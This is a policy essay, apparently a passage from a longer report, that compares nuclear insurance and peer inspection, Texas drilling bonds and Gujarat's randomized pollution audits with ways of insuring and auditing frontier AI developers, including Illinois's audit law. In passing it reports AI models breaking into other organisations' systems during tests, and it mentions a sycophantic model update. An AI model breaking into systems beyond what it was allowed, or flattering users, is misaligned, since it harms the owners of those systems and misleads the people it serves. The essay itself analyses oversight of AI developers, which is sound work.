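Insurance premiums have probably been a weak incentive for safety. American Nuclear Insurers inspects plants and adjusts their premiums, which in the past ranged from 20% below to 30% above the standard rate. The average site now pays about $1.5 million a year, so if that range still applied, the worst plant would pay about $750,000 more than the best. An INPO executive says in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) that even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. The threat of losing its insurance or licence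 matters far more to an operator than a discount.

### How much safer the plants became

By 2011 the industry's rate of radiation accidents had fallen to a sixth of its 1980s level, and automatic emergency shutdowns were much rarer. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979. Rees credits self-regulation for much of this change and calls its success surprising.

Rees studied one industry in depth but had no similar industry without an INPO to compare it with. The NRC was changing too. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell describe how it required better control rooms and more training within a year of the accident, then inspected plants more often and demanded more detailed reports. In the late 1980s it kept several plants closed for years. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) offers some evidence that government scrutiny improves safety. It found that a reactor later had about 4% fewer reportable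 safety events when regulators had spent 10% longer reviewing its operating licence. Nobody has separated the NRC's effect from INPO's, but Peach Bottom suggests that each was more effective because of the other.

From the late 1990s, about half of American reactors passed from companies with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety and undo these gains. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at plants that were sold and plants that were not, and found that safety improved at those that were sold.

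That result is fragile. Hausman counted emergency shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement actions, which are so rare that the estimates are imprecise. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected several problems in research of this kind and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. That effect lost statistical significance when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. The safest reading is that competition did no visible harm. The comparison suggests that the system of oversight by INPO and the NRC can survive competition, but it can't show how much either contributed, because both groups of plants were under their oversight.

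### A compulsory insurer for AI catastrophes

Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, proposes requiring a few frontier developers to insure against specified catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the failure of critical infrastructure. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer. A developer could not use a captive, an insurer that it owns and that covers only that developer, because a captive would have no independent reason to make the developer more careful.

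Trout contrasts this with requiring many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm. Under that requirement, insurers would compete for the routine business and exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them, as many already do. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell policies of $2 billion. After talking to them, Trout expects they might cover a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10% of the amount insured. Nuclear sites pay about 0.3% for their $500 million policies. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly at a higher price if the developers did not. The mutual could borrow engineers from its members, as INPO does, and pay for safety research that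 benefits them all.

A $2 billion policy is less than 1% of the money Anthropic had after its share offering, so it would add almost nothing to what the company could pay victims. The main benefit of insurance now would be an inspector that could refuse to cover a careless developer.

### Whether insurers could judge the risk

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent for AI insurance. According to Trout, they think insurers will struggle to tell safe AI developers from dangerous ones and will set premiums by cruder measures, such as a company's size and industry.

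Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, take a more favourable view of cyber insurance, because insurers can charge badly protected companies more or turn them away. Trout adds that American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in 2017, despite a single attack that cost insurers worldwide about $3 billion. Exclusions helped the insurers make money, but their profits are not evidence that their customers became harder to hack. Trout accepts that the overall figures are weak evidence of how well insurers priced each customer's risk.

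Trout has two better replies. Insurers can require particular precautions without calculating exactly how much each one reduces risk, as cyber insurers do when they require customers to use multi-factor authentication. And even a crude premium that rises with the scale of a developer's operations would discourage the developer from expanding recklessly.

Insurers lack records of past AI catastrophes, but they also had few records of nuclear accidents. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while the government estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. This is encouraging for AI insurance, although the study came two years after Three Mile Island, so insurers may already have learned from the accident.

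Their estimate of 1 in 400 per reactor per year did not stay accurate. Roughly 100 reactors have run for more than 40 years since then, so at those odds we would expect about ten further serious accidents, and there have been none. The risk must have fallen considerably as the plants improved.

AI is changing much faster than nuclear plants, and perhaps for the worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold in the two years between INPO inspections. The paper recommends that insurers rely on tests of current models instead of past losses. INPO also collects data between inspections, including the number of events at each plant (American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, 2026). An AI inspector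 would need to rely far more on such monitoring.

Better tests may not solve the problem, because METR had doubts even about Anthropic's own methods, and an insurer would start out knowing less about the models than Anthropic does.

### Caps, collusion and weaker regulation

A cap on liability can subsidise companies for shifting risk onto others. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, still recommends one because insurers can't offer unlimited cover. Bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so a cap well above that limit should not make it less careful. Trout doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make companies more careful.

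That defence has become weak, because a $200 billion cap would now shield most of the value of Anthropic's shares from victims' claims. A law could avoid this by requiring insurance for the first few billion dollars and leaving the developer liable for everything above that.

Rivals that own their insurer could also collude. They could agree on weak standards or set requirements that only established companies could meet. If no developer could operate without the mutual's cover, its members would in effect decide who could compete with them. Trout (2024) suggests the government could regulate premiums. The government would also have to hear appeals from companies that the mutual refused to insure.

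Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company against normal practice in its industry, so a single insurer for the whole industry could reduce its payouts by keeping normal practice undemanding. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, which removes that incentive.

Honest cooperation can also raise legal problems. Oil executives feared that joint safety work could expose them to claims under antitrust law, which forbids competitors from colluding. Trout argues that a government mandate would protect developers who cooperate on safety. The protection would need to be narrow, because an agreement to delay dangerous models might also keep prices high.

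Private inspection can also become an excuse for weaker public regulation. In 2004 the American securities regulator began a voluntary programme that let large investment banks assess their own risks. It ended the programme in 2008, after Bear Stearns collapsed, and called it a failure. Something similar may be starting in nuclear power. Camacho reports that the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and that its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. But that culture stays strong partly because the government could act.

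### How frontier developers differ from reactor operators

The operators who founded INPO had several advantages that frontier developers lack:

| | Reactor operators after 1979 | Frontier developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Most rarely competed for customers | They compete intensely for customers and investors |
| Technology | A few well-known designs at fixed sites | New models every few months, built with secret methods |
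| Experience of disaster | A partial meltdown that alarmed the country | Break-ins during tests that injured nobody |
| Government power | The NRC could revoke a licence | No formal licence, though the government has forced one developer to withdraw models |

Competition weakens companies' sense that they are hostages of each other. An electricity company gained few customers when a plant in another state shut down, whereas Anthropic's forced withdrawal of its best models in June 2026 gave its rivals a chance to win customers. AI developers would all suffer from a catastrophe that turned the public against AI, but they may benefit from one another's smaller failures, which inspectors would find most often.

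Competition did no visible harm at the reactors Hausman studied. But their owners earned money only while the plants were running, so an emergency shutdown immediately cost them income. An AI developer, by contrast, can keep selling its products after a dangerous event in its own tests, as Anthropic did after Claude's break-ins.

New nuclear companies are a closer comparison with AI developers, and they have been slow to join INPO. Nine companies, several of them Silicon Valley start-ups, are in a government programme to get new kinds of reactor running quickly. Camacho found in April 2026 that only one of them belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, which Sam Altman has backed, hoped to join that year. An adviser to a third said it was too early to commit without knowing what the NRC would require. Most of these companies have never run a reactor, and they may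 join once they need insurance. Their hesitation still suggests that INPO's near-universal membership depends on outside pressure.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The closest AI counterpart to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to develop and share safety practices. Trout sees it as the possible "germ" of an AI equivalent, with "a very long way to go". Like INPO, it is funded by competitors, who use it to exchange information about shared dangers. But there is no public evidence that it inspects its members, grades them in front of one another's chief executives or can put their insurance at risk.

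Frontier AI developers would find it hard to add inspections by rivals' engineers. INPO borrowed inspectors from 25 other companies that mostly did not compete with the plant they were visiting, whereas a frontier developer's inspectors would come from a few direct competitors. Anthropic, for example, would be unlikely to show OpenAI's staff the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment.

The Forum could copy the grades more easily. Independent evaluators such as METR could inspect each developer and give the other chief executives only a number from 1 to 5, which would reveal almost nothing about how a model works. A poor grade, such as a 4, might embarrass a chief executive into making changes, but one determined to win the race could ignore it because no insurer or regulator would yet act on it.

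## Compulsory bonds for oil drillers and randomly assigned pollution auditors

In the nuclear industry, peer inspection and stricter regulation arrived together, so nobody can say how much each achieved. The evidence is better for two other corrections, because researchers could compare companies under a new rule with similar companies that were not. Texas required oil and gas producers to guarantee money for cleaning up their wells. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers and the pollution regulator assigned auditors to factories at random instead of letting the factories choose. Environmental damage fell in both places. However, bonds work best when someone can estimate the cost of the harm, and audits work best when someone can independently check what the auditor reports, and AI developers only partly meet those conditions.

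### Why Texas drillers could walk away

An oil well that has stopped producing can pollute groundwater unless somebody seals it. The operator is supposed to pay, but by then the well earns nothing. A company with few assets may do better to go bankrupt and leave the state with an "orphan" well, which is the judgment-proof problem on a small scale. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies what happened when Texas made it harder for companies to leave their wells to the state. Most of the companies were tiny. According to the paper's *Online Appendix*, a fifth of Texas producers had yearly revenue below about $27,000, and four-fifths had less than about $1.05 million.

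Texas already asked operators for a bond, a guarantee to pay the state up to a fixed sum if the operator failed to clean up. But operators had cheap alternatives, according to the House Research Organization, which analyses bills for Texas legislators. An operator with an acceptable environmental record could pay $100 a year instead, and another option was a fee of 3% of the bond. McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III* puts the bond for an operator with one to ten wells at $25,000, so the 3% fee would have been $750. A 2001 law removed these alternatives, and from March 2002 every operator needed a bond or similar security.

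Suppose a company has $30,000 in the bank and two worn-out wells that would cost $12,000 each to seal. Its owners can seal the wells and keep $6,000, or pay themselves the $30,000 and let the company fail. If the state holds $25,000 of the money as a deposit, letting the company fail leaves them with only $5,000, so they do slightly better by sealing the wells and getting the deposit back.

Most operators buy a bond from an insurer instead of depositing cash, which puts the insurer's own money at risk. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers base the price on a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. A careless driller therefore pays more or cannot buy a bond.

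### What the bond requirement changed

Texas producers renew their operating licences once a year, in a month that the regulator assigns. Each company needed a bond from its first renewal after the rule began. In August 2002, for example, the rule already applied to about half the companies, though all faced the same oil price. Companies with different renewal months had similar output and numbers of leases, so the timing of the requirement was close to random.

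Using this calendar, Boomhower found that the smallest 80% of companies cut their oil and gas output by about 5% when the rule reached them. Renewals in the three years before and after produced no comparable drop.

Many small companies left the industry altogether. These are the yearly exit rates among companies that were already producing before 1997:

| Size of company | Year before the rule | Year the rule took effect | Year after |
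|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

A fall in the oil price or a national recession could also drive out small companies, so Boomhower compared Texas with Louisiana, a neighbouring state with a similar industry and no such change. This comparison gave an estimated effect of 7.5 percentage points in the rule's first year, close to the 5 to 7 points estimated from Texas alone.

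Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. In the year the rule took effect, 12.8% of the better leases held by the smallest 60% of companies changed hands, compared with 3.9% in neighbouring years. The production that disappeared was mainly expensive output that may have done more harm than good.

The number of orphan wells left by departing companies fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water protection rules fell by roughly a quarter. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

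The evidence on blowouts matters most for tail risks, but it is the weakest. Blowouts are rare, and Boomhower could count them only for the whole state. The fall is also measured from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before any company needed a bond under it. With Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall shrinks to 51%, with a margin of error from about 5% to about 97%. The evidence on orphan wells is stronger because the Louisiana comparison barely changes the estimate, but sealing an old well is an expected cost rather than a rare disaster.

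The American Economic Association reports that the drillers with the worst environmental records were the ones that left, though some harmless companies may have left too. According to the House Research Organization, supporters of a 2003 bill to loosen the rule said that many small producers could not find a bond at a reasonable price, which is a fair complaint about any rule that lets insurers decide who may operate.

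Companies can also avoid clean-up costs by selling a well before it runs dry. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue American wells often pass to low-revenue companies, and that wells are less likely to be sealed after such transfers. A bond pays only up to its limit. In Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland’s Water Reserve* (2026), a bankruptcy lawyer says of oilfield pollution in Texas that "if the money is gone, the money is gone".

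### Factories that chose their own auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

The system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

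Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They chose about half at random and changed four things for those plants:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
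- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the engineers repeated some readings there too, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

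### How the auditors and factories responded

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke. When the engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants they had been assigned to than at plants that had hired them. Better auditors volunteering for the trial therefore can't explain the drop in false readings.

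About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants with assigned auditors averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. Part of the estimated reduction depends on a few extreme readings, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap them.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in under 10% of cases when its inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, compared with over 70% when the reading was more than ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where plants were likely to face a severe penalty.

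Duflo and colleagues could not test each of the four changes separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but other things could have changed that year. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay alone would let auditors keep the extra money, while rechecks would achieve less if a reputation for leniency still won customers. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers doing the rechecks might start colluding with the auditors. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

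### Whether a bond would restrain an AI developer

For a driller with few assets, a $25,000 bond could be most of what the owners stood to lose. A bond would change much less for a large AI developer. Anthropic could already pay a $20 billion claim, so posting that sum would give its owners little more to lose. Nobody could guarantee a bond large enough for a $5 trillion disaster.

Driving out the weakest companies might not help either. It helped in Texas because the larger drillers had better records. But four of the largest AI developers have admitted that their models broke into other organisations' systems. Research modelling the race has also produced conflicting results on whether fewer competitors would make it safer.

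Bonds suit smaller accidents whose cost can be measured afterwards, such as a break-in during a hacking test. The victim can add up what it spent on restoring its systems, and the state could base the size of the bond on that amount. An insurer guaranteeing the bond would also want to know whether the test machines were cut off from the internet, and its inspector might have found that Anthropic's were connected.

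A bond requirement would probably matter most for contractors. Irregular, which built the tests in which Claude broke into real systems, is likely to have far less money than the developers it works for. If only developers had to post a bond, they could pass their riskiest tests to companies that couldn't pay for an accident, much as oil companies sell ageing wells to financially weaker owners. To prevent this, the law would have to require a bond for each test, whoever runs it.

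### What an AI auditor could measure

In Gujarat, anyone with the right equipment could take a second reading from the same chimney. Some facts about AI developers are just as easy to check. A second auditor could find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether its monitoring was switched on, who could copy the model's weights, and whether a repeated test gives a similar score.

Other properties have no agreed measure, such as how likely a model is to act against its developer's intentions, and METR doubted Anthropic's own methods for judging that. Tomei and colleagues favour audits as a way to make AI companies more careful, but they also accept that many AI systems are opaque, which makes their weaknesses hard to assess.

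Repeating a test can confirm the result without showing that it was the right test to run. A second auditor who reran OpenAI's tests before the company released its sycophantic update in April 2025 would probably have found the same good results, because none of the tests covered sycophancy. Gujarat's regulator avoided this problem by choosing which pollutants auditors measured.

Rechecks also deter dishonest auditors less when the truth is hard to establish. Suppose a lenient report would earn an auditor $2 million in future work. If a recheck is 20% likely and always exposes a false report, a penalty of more than $10 million should keep the auditor honest. If rechecks expose only a quarter of false reports, the chance of being caught falls to 5% and the penalty has to exceed $40 million.

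### Illinois's audit law

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The law applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check its compliance.

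The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* can be set beside the two systems in Gujarat:

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's experiment | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | The developer |
| Limits on pay | None that worked | Flat fee, later with a bonus for accuracy | Pay cannot depend on the result |
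| Who rechecks | Almost nobody | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings | Nobody has to |
| Limit on repeat audits | Three years in a row | New random assignment each year | None |

The Illinois law has the same main weakness as the system that failed in Gujarat: an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The developer can't pay more for a favourable report, but it can hire a different auditor the following year. The law bans financial ties between the two beyond the audit fee. It requires auditors to have relevant expertise but, unlike Gujarat, does not require a state certificate.

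The auditor's access is better protected. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits are understandable for trade secrets, but they would make it harder to recheck the audit later. The developer must still keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years after that.

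The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. State officials can ask for the report too, but the developer may still black out trade secrets and security details. The lead auditor has to sign the report, describe the methods and disclose conflicts of interest, so a bad audit could damage that person's reputation. Duflo and colleagues think reputation works better in a market with few auditors, though they doubt it is enough without oversight.

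Trade groups including NetChoice opposed the audits as premature because AI has no certified auditors or settled standards. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) replies that the 2028 start leaves time to develop them, and that the audit is modest because it checks only whether a developer follows its own published plan, not whether the plan is good enough. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. The Daily Herald reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications and the contents of the audit had answered concerns from Anthropic and others. New York had also planned to require audits but dropped the requirement after months of negotiation.

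Auditors could usefully check companies against their own promises without having to measure catastrophic risk. If OpenAI's Illinois plan kept its 2025 rule about halting work on Critical models, an auditor could use internal records to establish whether the company had obeyed it, which outsiders could not do with Astra. But these audits also give developers a reason to promise less. NYU Stern points out that several companies already write that they "may" consult outside experts, a promise they would keep whether or not they consulted anyone.

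The penalties are also small. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while Anthropic's contracted spending for the year from September 2026 averages about $3 million every 22 minutes. The fines apply to developers, not to auditors who mislead the public. In Gujarat, by contrast, factories cut their pollution where an honest report could lead to their electricity being cut off.

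Illinois could fix part of this before 2028 by building on its law, which already makes large developers share the state's costs of administering it. Legislators could use the same fee to pay auditors from a common fund, let the state choose them from a list of qualified organisations, and pay a second team to repeat a random part of each audit. With only a handful of developers and few qualified auditors, the choice would be less random than in Gujarat, and an assignment might have to last several years so that the auditor could learn how the company works. But even then, the developer could not dismiss an auditor for a bad report.
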